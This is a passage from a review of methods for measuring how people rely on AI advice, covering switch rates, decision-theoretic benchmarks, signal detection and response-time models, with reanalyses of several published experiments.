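Campagner and colleagues applied the dominance measures, along with several new ones, to four diagnostic studies. They report a total of 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions, although the four samples they describe add up to 314 people. In every study, the clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final diagnosis.

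One of the new measures, the influence index, is the change in clinicians' agreement with the AI from their first answers to their final ones, corrected for agreement expected by chance. An index of zero means that the clinicians agreed with the AI no more after seeing its advice than before.

| Study | Clinicians | Final agreement with the AI | Switched to the AI's answer (share of all cases) | Influence index |
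|---|---|---|---|---|
| Endoscopy videos | 274 | 81% | 7% | 0.13 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | 21 | 79% | 10% | 0.18 |
| Spine X-rays | 7 | 72% | 19% | 0.27 |
| Knee MRI scans | 12 | 71% | 3% | 0.00 |

The X-ray and MRI studies show why agreement is a poor guide. Final agreement was almost identical, but the clinicians who read X-rays switched to the AI's answer in about one case in five and the radiologists who read MRI scans in about one in thirty. Nearly all of the radiologists' agreement with the AI was there before they saw its advice. (Campagner and colleagues divide switches by all cases. On that basis X's switch fraction would be 0.21 instead of 0.70, so readers who compare figures between papers have to check the denominator.)

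The MRI radiologists had an aversion ratio of 6.9. When they were wrong and the AI was right, they stuck to their own answer six or seven times as often as they switched. Campagner and colleagues conclude that the radiologists ignored correct advice too often and suggest an information campaign about what the technology can do. This seems premature, because the radiologists were right 79% of the time alone and the simulated AI 80%, so a radiologist who followed every piece of advice would have gained one percentage point. Switching more often would help them only if they could tell which advice was right, and the campaign would not teach them that.

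People also differ in ways the averages don't show. In the ECG study, novices who received plain advice changed their answer in about a quarter of cases, always to the AI's answer. Experts changed theirs in fewer than one case in ten.

Another of the new measures, appropriate influence, is harder to accept. Campagner and colleagues count appropriate responses and compare the total with what chance would produce. The count includes some cases where the clinician and the AI agreed from the start. A shared right answer counts if the clinician became more confident after seeing the advice, and a shared wrong answer counts if the clinician became less confident. The result was negative in three of the four studies, which would mean that clinicians responded to advice less appropriately than expected by chance.

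In the X-ray study, however, appropriate influence was −0.22 even though the odds of a right answer doubled after the advice. The likely cause is the model of chance, which assumes that confidence always goes up or down, with equal probability. On a six-point scale, many clinicians will leave their rating unchanged, and those already at the top can't raise it. The assumption therefore sets the chance level too high, so ordinary behaviour looks worse than random.

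The studies' sample sizes are also uneven. Seven orthopaedists reading 12 X-rays each made only 84 decisions, whereas the endoscopy study supplied about 12,000, so any pooled figure for the four studies mostly reflects endoscopy. The most useful finding from the four studies is the contrast between agreement and influence, which doesn't depend on pooling.

### Experiments without a first answer

Researchers can estimate how advice changes answers on average without asking for a first answer if they randomly assign people to see the advice or not. They can't tell whose answers changed, so they can't calculate RAIR or RSR.

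The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues worked this way. Besides the AI's overall advice, some participants saw two separate verdicts, one based on the photographs and one on the technical details. Mishra and colleagues compared cars where the two verdicts agreed with cars where they conflicted. They had chosen the cars so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time in both groups, which meant that agreement between the verdicts was no evidence that the advice was right.

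Participants treated it as evidence anyway. When the verdicts agreed, people who could see them followed right advice 80% of the time, up from 71% without the display, and overrode wrong advice only 25% of the time, down from 37.5%. When the verdicts conflicted, the display made almost no difference. With or without it, people followed right advice in about 69% of cases and overrode wrong advice in about 46%. Mishra and colleagues had instead predicted that a visible conflict would make people more wary.

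Because assignment was random, we can be fairly confident that the display caused the rise in agreement. We know less about individual decisions, because Mishra and colleagues didn't record people's first answers or whether they looked at the separate verdicts. People who didn't react to a conflict may not have noticed it, or may have seen it and not known what to make of it. The figures for wrong advice come from only eight cars of each kind.

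Sometimes the best first answer is "I don't know." *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people. Participants got six questions about visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in an animated film, and could always decline to answer. Only some could consult an AI, and the researchers chose questions that it nearly always got wrong.

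Participants declined to answer 17% to 44% of the questions without the AI, depending on the experiment and condition, and 1% to 8% with it. The effect was just as large in the last experiment, where the advice appeared automatically instead of on request. Three of the experiments paid some participants ten cents for each right answer and took away ten cents for each wrong one, so that declining was better than a bad guess. These payments made participants consult the AI a little less where they had the choice. In the experiment that reminded participants of the payments at every question, the payments raised the share of questions they declined from 2% to 8% with the AI and from 32% to 41% without it.

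In the unpaid conditions of those three experiments, right answers fell from 27.5% without the AI to 9.2% with it. On at least 18 of every 100 questions, the AI led people to give up a right answer they would have reached alone, so its effect was not limited to prompting guesses where they would otherwise have declined to answer. Marcoccia and colleagues find this striking because people who receive advice from others usually move only about a third of the way towards it.

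The standard measures would have missed much of this effect, even if people had recorded an answer before seeing the advice. RAIR and RSR classify answers as right or wrong, with no category for "I don't know". If a researcher scored "I don't know" as wrong, a person who first gave that response and then adopted the AI's false answer would appear not to have changed. That change can matter a great deal in medicine or law, because someone who admits to not knowing may look for the answer.

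Marcoccia and colleagues argue that their results can't reflect sensible delegation, since the advice was usually wrong. That holds if we judge by outcome, but participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions to defeat the AI. Other language models the researchers tried, including GPT-5.5, were frequently right on all but the hardest question, so someone used to such systems had some reason to expect a good answer. Following the advice may therefore have been reasonable by the standard of strategy-graded reliance. Nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same degree when the AI is usually right. With such an AI, giving an answer instead would often be an improvement.

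### Changing an answer without checking the advice

Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants who overrode the AI had looked for the answer elsewhere. Two-step tasks have the same gap, because a changed answer shows that the advice had an effect but not how the person used it.

Y may have got her figures by going back to the evidence each time, as a careful user would, or by simply taking the AI's answer whenever she felt unsure of her own. She keeps her answer in nine of the ten cases where only she is right, and takes the AI's in ten of the twenty where only the AI is right. Relying on her confidence would give exactly these figures if she felt sure of her answer in nine of the first ten cases and ten of the other twenty. She would then show real discrimination between good and bad advice without verifying any of it, because she could sense when her own answers were less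 reliable.

That is good enough for many purposes. But if the AI began to make a new kind of error on questions that Y finds hard, she would accept every such error by following the rule, and her earlier RAIR and RSR would not have shown this risk.

Unchanged answers are just as ambiguous. A doctor who keeps a wrong diagnosis despite correct advice may have dismissed the advice at a glance, or may have reread the scan and misjudged it again. Training in reading scans would help only in the second case.

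RAIR and RSR also exclude the cases where checking is perhaps most valuable. X and Y each make 21 errors, ten of them on questions where the AI made the same mistake. Disagreement gives a person a reason to look again, but when the AI confirms a wrong answer, only a user who routinely checks is likely to find the error.

### How asking for a first answer changes the decision

All measures that depend on who was right at first require people to answer both before and after seeing the advice. Answering first also affects how people treat the advice. As noted in the first section, veterinary radiologists who answered first used the AI less, while puzzle solvers who answered first used ChatGPT more.

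In *Not All Trust is the Same*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment with 298 people recruited online. Participants imagined working in a university's student support office and used the grades and background of 15 students to judge whether each would graduate or drop out. A simulated AI also made a prediction for each student and was wrong about four of them. About half of the participants saw the AI's prediction from the start, and the others gave their own answer before seeing it.

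The odds of following wrong advice were about 1.6 times as high in the two-step group. Spillner and colleagues had expected that answering first might protect people, as an earlier experiment by Buçinca and colleagues had found. The two-step group agreed with the AI only slightly more often overall, and that difference may be due to chance. Before seeing the advice, the two-step group was right 67% of the time. Final accuracy across all participants was 73%, the same as the AI's.

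Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already put time into a case were more open to the AI's suggestion afterwards. But they counted any agreement with wrong advice as over-reliance, so the figure includes participants who had made the same mistake before they saw the AI's prediction. Another explanation is that people may be less likely to reconsider a wrong answer once they have written it down and seen the AI confirm it. The first answers could help decide between these explanations, since they show how many of the errors came before the advice. Under either explanation, the result might have been different if the wrong predictions had been about four other students, since every participant saw the same four.

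Together with the earlier experiments, this suggests that the effect of answering first depends on the task and the people, and that nobody can yet predict its direction for a new workplace. If a hospital measures RAIR and RSR in a two-step trial but then installs software that shows the advice immediately, it can't assume that its doctors will behave as they did in the trial. Spillner and colleagues recommend using the two-step task to study how people's judgement complements the AI's, and testing in the intended workflow before relying on the results.

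The hospital could combine the two by randomly assigning doctors to a one-step or a two-step version of the same cases. It could then calculate each group's agreement fraction and accuracy score, separately for right and wrong advice. If these are similar in both groups, the RAIR and RSR from the two-step group probably describe the one-step group fairly well too. If they differ widely, as they did for wrong advice in Spillner and colleagues' experiment, the RAIR and RSR apply only to doctors who answer before seeing the advice.

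## Comparison with an ideal decision-maker

User X from the previous section scored 79 on 100 yes-or-no questions, one point less than the AI alone. He would have done better by copying the AI, so he seems to have relied on it too little. Yet he lost six points by accepting wrong advice and only five by rejecting right advice, so he also seems to have relied on it too much.

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu, Hartline and Hullman) reports that published experiments often produce the same contradiction. It resolves the contradiction by comparing the person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information and uses it as well as possible. This comparison defines strategy-graded reliance exactly.

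### The best score X could expect

The framework treats an assisted decision as a choice between two recommendations, the person's own unaided answer and the AI's. The reliance level covers only the cases where these differ:

reliance level = probability that the final answer is the AI's, given that the AI's answer differs from the person's own

In a yes-or-no task, this level is the switch fraction, which for X is 21 of 30, or 0.70. The framework adds a way to work out what the level should have been.

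Suppose that 18 of the disagreements are about history and 12 are about sport, and that X can see which is which. The AI is right on 16 of the 18 history questions but only 4 of the 12 sport questions, and X is right on the rest.

The *rational baseline* is the best score for someone who always uses the same source:

baseline = the larger of the person's expected score alone and the AI's expected score alone

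X gets 70 alone and the AI gets 80, so the baseline is 80. Anything above it is complementary performance.

The *rational benchmark* is the best score for someone who can choose case by case:

benchmark = expected score when the decision-maker always picks the recommendation with the higher expected score, given everything visible at the time

The ideal user takes the AI's answer on history and keeps her own on sport. She gets 16 of the history disagreements and 8 of the sport disagreements right, plus the 60 questions that she and the AI both answer correctly, for a total of 84. The possible gain from combining the two sources is therefore 84 − 80 = 4 points.

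The ideal decision-maker follows the AI in 18 of 30 disagreements, so the appropriate reliance level is 0.60, and X over-relies. She still gets six disagreements wrong, two on history and four on sport. In this comparison those six are bad luck, although outcome grading would count them as two cases of over-reliance and four of under-reliance.

### Two sources of loss

X's reliance level is too high by 0.10, but we can't tell from this figure how much the excess lowered his expected score. If he and the AI were equally likely to be right on every question, any reliance level would give the same expected score. The framework therefore measures the loss in points.

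To do this, it uses a third score, the best an ideal user could expect if she had to follow the AI exactly as often as X does. X follows the AI on 21 questions, so the ideal user would follow it on all 18 history questions and on three sport questions. She can expect the AI to get one of those three right, whereas she would have got two right on her own. She therefore loses one point, and her expected score is 83.

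| Symbol | Meaning | Value for X |
|---|---|---|
| R∅ | baseline: always the same source | 80 |
| R | benchmark: best choice in each case | 84 |
| Δ | possible gain, R − R∅ | 4 |
| Rᵐ | benchmark at the person's own reliance level | 83 |
| B | the person's actual score | 79 |

The distance between the benchmark and X's score then splits in two:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) ÷ Δ = (84 − 83) ÷ 4 = 0.25

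discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) ÷ Δ = (83 − 79) ÷ 4 = 1.0

X loses one point by following the AI too often and four by following it on the wrong questions. The two losses add up to more than 1 because he ended below the baseline. His choices of when to follow the AI were still better than random, since following it in a random 70% of disagreements would average only 77.

This resolves the contradiction. X does follow the AI too often, but that is a small part of his problem. The two losses need different remedies. Telling people how accurate the AI is overall may correct how often they follow it, while reducing discrimination loss requires helping them recognise cases where the AI is weak. In practice, a remedy for one loss will probably affect the other, as the framework's paper acknowledges.

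### Three experiments reanalysed

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* applies these measures to three published experiments. In the first, Lai and Tan (2019) asked people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or deceptive, with varying amounts of AI help, and ranked the kinds of help by how well people did. The reanalysis found that no kind of help had much chance of producing complementary performance, because the AI was so much better than the participants that the benchmark was barely higher than the score for always following it. In the five conditions that displayed the AI's verdict, participants followed it too seldom. Even an ideal user with their reliance level would have scored below the AI alone.

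Lai and Tan had also tested explanations of the AI's verdict. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, prove that an ideal user gains nothing from an explanation, because software computes it from the case and the prediction, which she already has. Explanations can help only people who have not made full use of these. In their own reanalysis of the hotel reviews, accuracy rose by 10 percentage points with a heatmap of the words that had influenced the AI, by 8 points with similar reviews as examples, and by 7 points with a heatmap that highlighted words at random. Random highlighting cannot have helped anyone understand a review. More likely, people accepted the AI's verdict more often when it came with a heatmap, as Lai and Tan had found, and this raises accuracy when the AI is much better than the person.

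For the second experiment, Bansal and colleagues (2021) chose an AI about as accurate as their participants, which leaves more room for the two to complement each other. On multiple-choice questions from a US law school admission test, people working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone. Explanations brought no further improvement. They raised accuracy when the AI was right and lowered it when the AI was wrong, so Bansal and colleagues suspected over-reliance. In the reanalysis, participants did follow the AI more often than an ideal user would, but this reduced their performance very little. Most of their shortfall from the benchmark was discrimination loss, so warning people to trust the AI less would probably not have helped much.

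Bansal and colleagues also had people judge whether book and beer reviews were positive. For this task, Guo and colleagues found that the explanations added almost no information beyond what people's unaided answers already reflected. Consistent with this, the explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. Researchers could have predicted this from a pilot study without explanations.

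In the third experiment, by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton (2021), people predicted whether defendants would be re-arrested, once as a probability and once as yes or no. The reanalysis scores both answers as 1 minus the squared distance from the outcome, where re-arrest counts as 1 and no re-arrest as 0. People scored higher on the probabilities, but part of this difference comes from the formula. Someone who answers 50% every time scores 0.75, which is more than the 0.70 for someone who gets 70% of the yes-or-no answers right.

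A comparison with unaided people is better evidence. Participants who had the AI's help gave probabilities that scored higher than those of unaided people, but their yes-or-no decisions scored about the same. They seem to have taken in some of the AI's information and then lost it when they turned a probability into a decision. Similarly, the oncologists in the first section improved their survival estimates but hardly changed their recommendations.

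In Fogliato and colleagues' study, some participants saw the AI's advice from the start, and others gave their own answer before seeing it. Accuracy did not clearly differ between the groups. The reanalysis first reports a lower reliance loss for those who answered first, but its appendix, which uses a more cautious estimate, describes reliance as better among those who saw the advice immediately. The effect of answering first is therefore as uncertain here as in the previous section's experiments.

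### Information that people leave unused

The two losses show how well a person chose between two answers. They don't show which facts the person overlooked. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, measure this by asking how much an ideal decision-maker would gain from a piece of information if she already knew the person's decision:

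complementary value of information = R(decision and information) − R(decision alone)

Here R( ) is the ideal decision-maker's expected score when she knows only what is in the brackets. The reasoning is that any information a person uses must affect their decisions. If the value is near zero, either the information is useless for the task or the person has already used it.

Guo and colleagues applied the measure to an earlier experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were genuine or deepfakes. With the value of all the available information set at 100%, the AI's predictions contained about 65% and people's unaided judgements about 15%. When people saw the AI's predictions, their judgements still contained only about 30%, less than half as much as the predictions themselves. The measure also gives some idea of what people missed. Knowing whether a face flickered would have improved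 the human judgements more than the AI's predictions.

People will not necessarily benefit most from the AI that has the most to add. Guo and colleagues tested this in an experiment with 421 people, who estimated the prices of 12 houses alone and then revised their estimates with an AI's help. Participants saw six facts about each house, but the researchers had given meaningless labels and altered numbers to two of them, the year of remodelling and a rating of the materials. One AI model used all six facts, and the other used only the four that people could interpret. The researchers added noise to the six-fact model's data to make the two models about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. The six-fact model still had more to add to people's own estimates.

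On average, the first model reduced people's errors by 6.2 percentage points and the second by 6.0, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With plain advice, the second model was slightly ahead (6.3 against 6.0). The first model had a clear advantage only when the screen highlighted the facts through which its prediction added new information (6.9 against 5.3). This result is less certain than it looks, because the significance tests treat each participant's 12 estimates as coming from 12 different people. The experiment supports the conclusion that people may need help to find a model's complementary information. This is narrower than the claim for which Guo and colleagues present it as evidence, that a model with more of this information helps people more.

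### Double counting and overconfidence

An ideal user never does worse with advice than without it, because she can ignore it. Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, analyse how real users can do worse. They prove that, for squared error and several other common ways of scoring decisions,

benefit of advice = value of what the AI adds to the person's own information − loss from using the advice badly

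Advice harms the person when the second term is larger than the first.

People can misuse advice by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If the doctor flags a patient, the chance of disease is 6.5%. If the AI also flags the patient, and its errors are independent of the doctor's, the chance rises to 83%. But if the AI rereads the same X-ray and always agrees with the doctor, the chance stays at 6.5%. A doctor who takes the agreement as confirmation may order a treatment that the patient very likely doesn't need.

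Economists call this mistake correlation neglect. In Amin and colleagues' model, a person who makes it still benefits from an AI that draws mostly on information she lacks. If a larger share of the AI's information overlaps with hers, a weak AI makes her decisions worse and only a stronger one improves them. With enough overlap, the better of the two should decide alone. The model is purely theoretical and assumes she knows exactly how accurate she and the AI are. It is still a useful warning for evaluators, because double counting makes people too sure when they and the AI agree, and reliance levels leave out those cases.

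People can also give their own information too much weight. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) had 1,501 people each classify 30 statements as true or false. Participants could search the web and saw the probability that each statement was true according to GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model when the experiment ran in 2024. They were right 73.5% of the time, compared with 73.3% if they had copied the AI.

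The near tie averages out two large differences in opposite directions. When the AI put the chance that a statement was true at 50%, participants were right 62% of the time, so their own judgement added a lot. When the AI's figure was below 33% or above 69%, they would have been more accurate if they had followed it. Agarwal and colleagues predicted that letting the AI decide the cases it was confident about, and leaving the rest to people, would raise accuracy to 75.1%. In a second experiment, they tested five arrangements, and accuracy in each was within 1.6 percentage points of what they had predicted.

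Agarwal and colleagues also compared assisted participants with an optimal classifier, a program that made the best use of the AI's probabilities and people's own assessments. At least 7.7% of participants' errors came from combining the two badly. Participants gave the AI's probabilities roughly the right weight, but were overconfident in what they knew or had found, and this was their main mistake. For example, 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. An evaluator who knew only the reliance level could not have distinguished this overconfidence from distrust of the AI, because both make people follow the AI too rarely. Agarwal and colleagues separated them by estimating how people combined their own information with the AI's to reach a final probability, which required further assumptions.

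A better AI can leave little for such an analysis to measure. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that if GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model of mid-2026, replaced GPT-4o, the best division of work between people and the AI would be negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. The possible gain would be close to zero, as it was for Lai and Tan's hotel reviews. Reliance loss and discrimination loss are both calculated by dividing by that gain, so very small differences in score would produce very large differences in loss.

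### What the comparison requires

To compare a person with an ideal user, an evaluator has to know what the person would have answered alone, what the right answer was and what information the person had.

One-step tasks do not record what a person would have answered without the AI. The framework lets analysts take that answer from other people who saw the same cases, but the reliance level then describes the group rather than any individual. The results also depend on how researchers code the answers. In a study of chest X-rays, Guo and colleagues found that each of five AI models could add at least 20% of the total information value to what radiologists' reports contained. However, they had used software to reduce each report to "positive", "negative" or "uncertain", so some of the seemingly missing information may have been in the reports' original wording.

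The benchmark takes its right answers from records, which may contain the wrong outcome, as in the earlier example of judges and re-arrest. When they do, the benchmark counts overriding the AI for a good reason as discrimination loss.

The result can depend heavily on what the analyst assumes the person knew. If X cannot tell history questions from sport questions, the ideal user's best policy is to follow the AI every time. The benchmark then falls to 80, the same as the baseline, so there is no possible gain to divide by. An analyst might instead treat each question as its own kind. The AI is then either always or never right within each kind, so the ideal user picks the right answer in all 30 disagreements and the benchmark rises to 90. X's discrimination loss would grow from 4 points to 10, although nobody could have known in advance which answers were right.

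This second error, overfitting, is a serious risk when every case is a different text or image. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* uses the overfitted figure as an upper limit. For a lower limit, it groups similar cases and checks on held-out data that the groups still predict who is right. The main results of the three reanalyses use the upper limit, which exaggerates how much better people could have done. The finding about Bansal and colleagues' experiment also holds with the lower limit, where discrimination loss was still the larger part.

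People may also know things that are missing from the data, as when a doctor notices that a patient looks unwell. In their work on explanations, Guo and colleagues suggest checking whether people's unaided decisions improve on the best prediction from the recorded information. If they do, people had information that wasn't recorded, and the benchmark should take their decisions into account.

A user can fall short of a correct benchmark through no fault of their own. The ideal user knows that the AI is good at history and bad at sport. If nobody told X this and he never saw how earlier answers turned out, he had no way to learn it. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, argue that researchers can call a decision flawed only if participants had enough information to work out the best one, including how the researchers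 would score them. Of 46 recent studies of AI-assisted decisions, 39 drew conclusions about people's shortcomings, but only ten of those 39 gave participants enough information in at least one condition.

The benchmark can also be too low. The ideal user only chooses between her own answer and the AI's, so she cannot correct an error they share. A user who caught some of the ten errors that X shares with the AI could score above 84, the highest score the framework allows.

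Finally, different behaviour can produce the same loss. X may have followed the AI on 17 of the 18 history questions and 4 of the 12 sport questions, which is close to the ideal policy, and been unlucky with the sport questions he picked. Or he may have followed it on 11 history questions and 10 sport questions. Both patterns fit his 15 helpful and 6 harmful switches and give a discrimination loss of 1.0. An evaluator can tell them apart by counting how often X followed the AI on each kind of question. Even if X followed the first pattern, he may have noticed that the AI is poor at sport, or he may be a sports fan who trusts his own memory and has never thought about the AI's record.

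## Models that infer the user's strategy from choices

Researchers can't observe how much weight a user gave to the AI's answers and how much to their own memory, but they can estimate it by modeling how such weights lead to choices and finding the weights that best reproduce the user's choices. The simplest models need only counts of accepted and rejected advice, while others also use confidence ratings, stated probabilities or response times. All of these models rely on assumptions about the unobserved steps, and a wrong assumption can produce a precise but misleading estimate.

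### Signal detection

Signal detection theory describes how well an observer picks out a faint signal, such as a blip on a radar screen, from background noise. Researchers apply it to advice by treating correct advice as the signal and looking only at cases where the person first disagreed with the AI. Following correct advice then counts as a hit, and following wrong advice as a false alarm.

In this model, each piece of advice gives the person an impression of how believable it is. Correct advice tends to seem more believable than wrong advice. The impressions from each kind form a bell curve, and the two curves overlap. In the basic model, they have the same width. The person follows any advice that seems more believable than a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations. Response bias, written *c*, is the position of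 the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two centres.

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that z(0.50) is 0, z(0.75) is 0.67 and z(0.10) is −1.28. X and Y, who both scored 79, come out very differently:

| User | Hit rate | False alarm rate | d′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
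| X | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.42 | −0.46 |
| Y | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.28 | 0.64 |

A d′ of zero means the person can't tell right advice from wrong. A negative *c* means a tendency to accept advice, and a positive *c* a tendency to reject it. Y's d′ is about three times X's, but she gains little from it because she is so reluctant to change her mind.

With these two numbers we can predict how each user would score if they became more or less willing to accept advice. If Y kept her d′ and adopted X's threshold, she would follow about 87% of right advice and 43% of wrong advice, and score 83. X can't score much above 80 with any threshold, and to get there he would have to accept nearly all the advice. Encouraging people to accept more advice would therefore make Y better than the AI, but X would just be copying it.

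Like RAIR and RSR, these estimates are unstable when there are few disagreements. Y accepted wrong advice once in ten cases. If she had accepted it twice, her d′ would be 0.84. If she had never accepted it, her d′ would be infinite, and analysts would have to adjust the counts to get a finite value.

Researchers also use d′ and *c* for the task itself, so readers need to check whether a d′ refers to spotting matches or to spotting good advice. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) follows work from the 1980s that treats the person and the system as two detectors of the same signal. In that work, the person may require less evidence for a signal once the system has reported one. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies this idea to forensic analysts who use AI to identify suspects. The analysts decide whether they have found a match as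 well as whether to trust the system. The system's design may lower the amount of evidence they require for a match, and measures of accuracy and agreement would not show this.

A low d′ for advice can be due to the AI rather than the user. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) uses a mathematical model and an experiment on perceptual judgements to show that people can do better with a less accurate AI if its stated confidence more reliably indicates when it is right.

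### Advice compared with independent judgements

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) fitted this model to ten datasets from earlier experiments. The datasets contain more than 41,000 decisions by 1,229 people on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting deepfakes and predicting re-arrest. People initially disagreed with the AI in about a third of cases. In those cases, they switched to its answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. These averages give a d′ of about 0.43 and a *c* of about 0.63, which is roughly X's sensitivity combined with Y's reluctance.

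Berger and colleagues compared this with a procedure in which nobody sees any advice. A person and the AI each answer independently. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person who also worked alone breaks the tie. This procedure was more accurate than advised individuals in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points and by about 4.5 overall.

The paper's abstract attributes the difference to people's inability to tell right advice from wrong, but the paper itself also cites their reluctance to accept advice. The averages suggest that reluctance matters far more. Tiebreakers sided with the AI in 71% of disagreements where it was right and 53% of those where it was wrong, a d′ of about 0.48. They were hardly better than advised people at telling the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, but they sided with it much more often, which helped because it was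 right 77% of the time. If advised people had kept their own d′ but sided with the AI as readily as tiebreakers did, about nine-tenths of the gap in disagreements would have closed.

The way to improve decisions differs between tasks. For Lai and Tan's hotel reviews, where the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%, Berger and colleagues found that people could have matched the tiebreak procedure by accepting more advice. For book reviews, people were right 88% of the time and the AI 84%. People's threshold for accepting advice was already close to neutral, so they could have matched the procedure only by becoming much better at recognising good advice. Explanations from the AI did not reliably raise this ability, measured by d′, in the datasets that included them.

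The comparison favours the tiebreak procedure in one respect, because the procedure can use two people while the advised person works alone. It needed the second person in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. It would be fairer to compare it with an advised person who can also consult a colleague. Berger and colleagues also simulated the procedure, by pairing answers that people had given separately. Real tiebreakers would know they were settling a dispute and might behave differently.

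The signal detection model correctly predicted whether advice or the tiebreak procedure would do better in 37 of 41 comparisons. This is limited evidence that people compare an impression with a threshold, as the model assumes. The model's parameters, d′ and *c*, are just the hit rate and the false alarm rate in another form. Anyone who knows those rates and how accurate the people and the AI are can calculate roughly how well advised people will do, whether or not people make that comparison.

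### Estimating reliance without a first answer

In four of the ten datasets, the people who saw the advice had not first answered alone. Berger and colleagues estimated how often they switched to the AI's answer by comparing them with a separate group that got no advice. For example, if 40% of unadvised people disagreed with the AI about a case and 30% of advised people did, a quarter of those who would have disagreed had presumably switched. This method estimates the group's switching rate but not any individual's.

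*AI-Assisted Decision-making* (Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) presents a model that estimates the rate for individuals. In its one-step experiment, 60 people sorted 256 blurred pictures into 16 categories, such as chair, bear and truck. They had an AI's help with 192 pictures and worked alone on the other 64. Each person used one of three versions of the AI, either less accurate than people, about as accurate, or more accurate.

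When the AI is right, the model gives the chance of a right final answer as

*p* + (1 − *p*) × *a*

where *p* is the person's chance of being right alone and *a* is the chance of switching to the AI's answer after a disagreement. Suppose someone would be right 60% of the time alone and is right 80% of the time when the AI is right. Then 0.6 + 0.4*a* = 0.8, so *a* is 0.5, and the person switches in half of the disagreements.

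The hard part is estimating *p*. Tejeda and colleagues used a method from test design that separates a student's ability from a question's difficulty. They estimated each person's ability from their answers to the 64 unaided pictures, and each picture's difficulty from other people's unaided answers to it. The model also estimates how confident the person would have been without help, because on aided pictures people rated their confidence only after seeing the advice.

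The estimates suggest that people relied on the AI selectively. They switched most when they were unsure and the AI was confident, and more often with the more accurate versions. Tejeda and colleagues found that the average participant's policy ranked between the 87th and 97th percentiles of randomly generated policies, depending on the version of the AI. The conditions were favourable, since almost everyone is good at recognising chairs and bears, and participants learned the right answer after every picture.

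To check the model, Tejeda and colleagues gave a two-step version of the task to 75 other people and counted their switches directly. The pattern of switches was much the same as the one the model had inferred, and final accuracy was similar, at 57%, 62% and 68% for the three versions of the AI in the one-step task and 56%, 61% and 65% in the two-step task. These results are good evidence for the model in this task, but the check works only where answering before seeing the advice doesn't change how people treat it. It did change how the veterinary radiologists in the first section treated advice, so a mismatch there would not have shown whether the model was wrong.

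The model assumes that people always reach their own answer before they consider the advice. Someone might instead read the AI's suggestion first, then glance at the picture to see whether "bear" is plausible. This person has no first answer, but the model still produces a switching rate for them. The model also assumes that, at given levels of confidence, people are as likely to switch to wrong advice as to right advice. It therefore cannot represent a user who catches the AI's mistakes by looking at the picture again, which is the behavior that matters most to an evaluator interested in verification.

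Users also fall into different types, so an average may not describe any of them. *Mix and Match* models the population as a mixture of several types, each of which relies on AI differently, and infers the types from a limited number of choices.

### Response times and air traffic control

When two people make the same choices, a difference in their speed is sometimes a clue to how they used the advice. Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues tested this with simulated air traffic in *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*. Twenty-four people each made 2,400 decisions about whether two aircraft would pass too close to each other. In half of the trials, they had advice that was right 90% of the time.

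Strickland and colleagues used an evidence accumulation model, in which evidence for "conflict" and evidence for "no conflict" build up separately. The first total to reach its threshold determines both the answer and the time it takes. Advice can speed up the answer it recommends (excitation) or slow down the opposite answer (inhibition). At the extreme, excitation would trigger a response before the person has taken in anything about the aircraft, whereas inhibition can't trigger a response by itself, so the person still needs evidence from the screen.

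If advice works by excitation, people should be faster when they agree with it. If it works by inhibition, they should be slower when they go against it. The results fitted inhibition better:

| Advice | Accuracy with advice | Accuracy on matched trials without advice | Time for right answers with advice | Time for right answers without advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 94% | 89% | 2.08 s | 2.03 s |
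| Wrong | 73% | 89% | 2.48 s | 2.02 s |

Correct advice made people more accurate but no faster, while people who correctly rejected wrong advice took almost half a second longer than they did without advice. In the fitted model, inhibition accounted for most of the effect and excitation for only a little. Strickland and colleagues also tried a version in which advice shifted the thresholds, but found no support for it.

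Participants had good reason to be careful. They knew that the penalty for accepting wrong advice was much larger than the penalty for rejecting right advice, and in the scoring it was nine times as large. The extra half second could also come from noticing that the advice contradicted their own judgment and looking at the aircraft again, which most people would call checking.

*Automated decision aids* (Strickland, Boag and colleagues, 2022) reports a later experiment that compared advice that was right 75% of the time with advice that was right 95% of the time. The less reliable aid mostly influenced how people judged the aircraft. With the more reliable aid, the advice itself counted as evidence for an answer, so it came closer to triggering the response. People who treated advice this way also tended to report more trust in the aid, whereas the earlier experiment had found no significant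 link between trust and performance. The model estimates how strongly advice pushed people towards an answer, so the result doesn't show that users of the 95% aid had stopped looking at the aircraft. It may be sensible to let advice from a reliable source have a strong influence.

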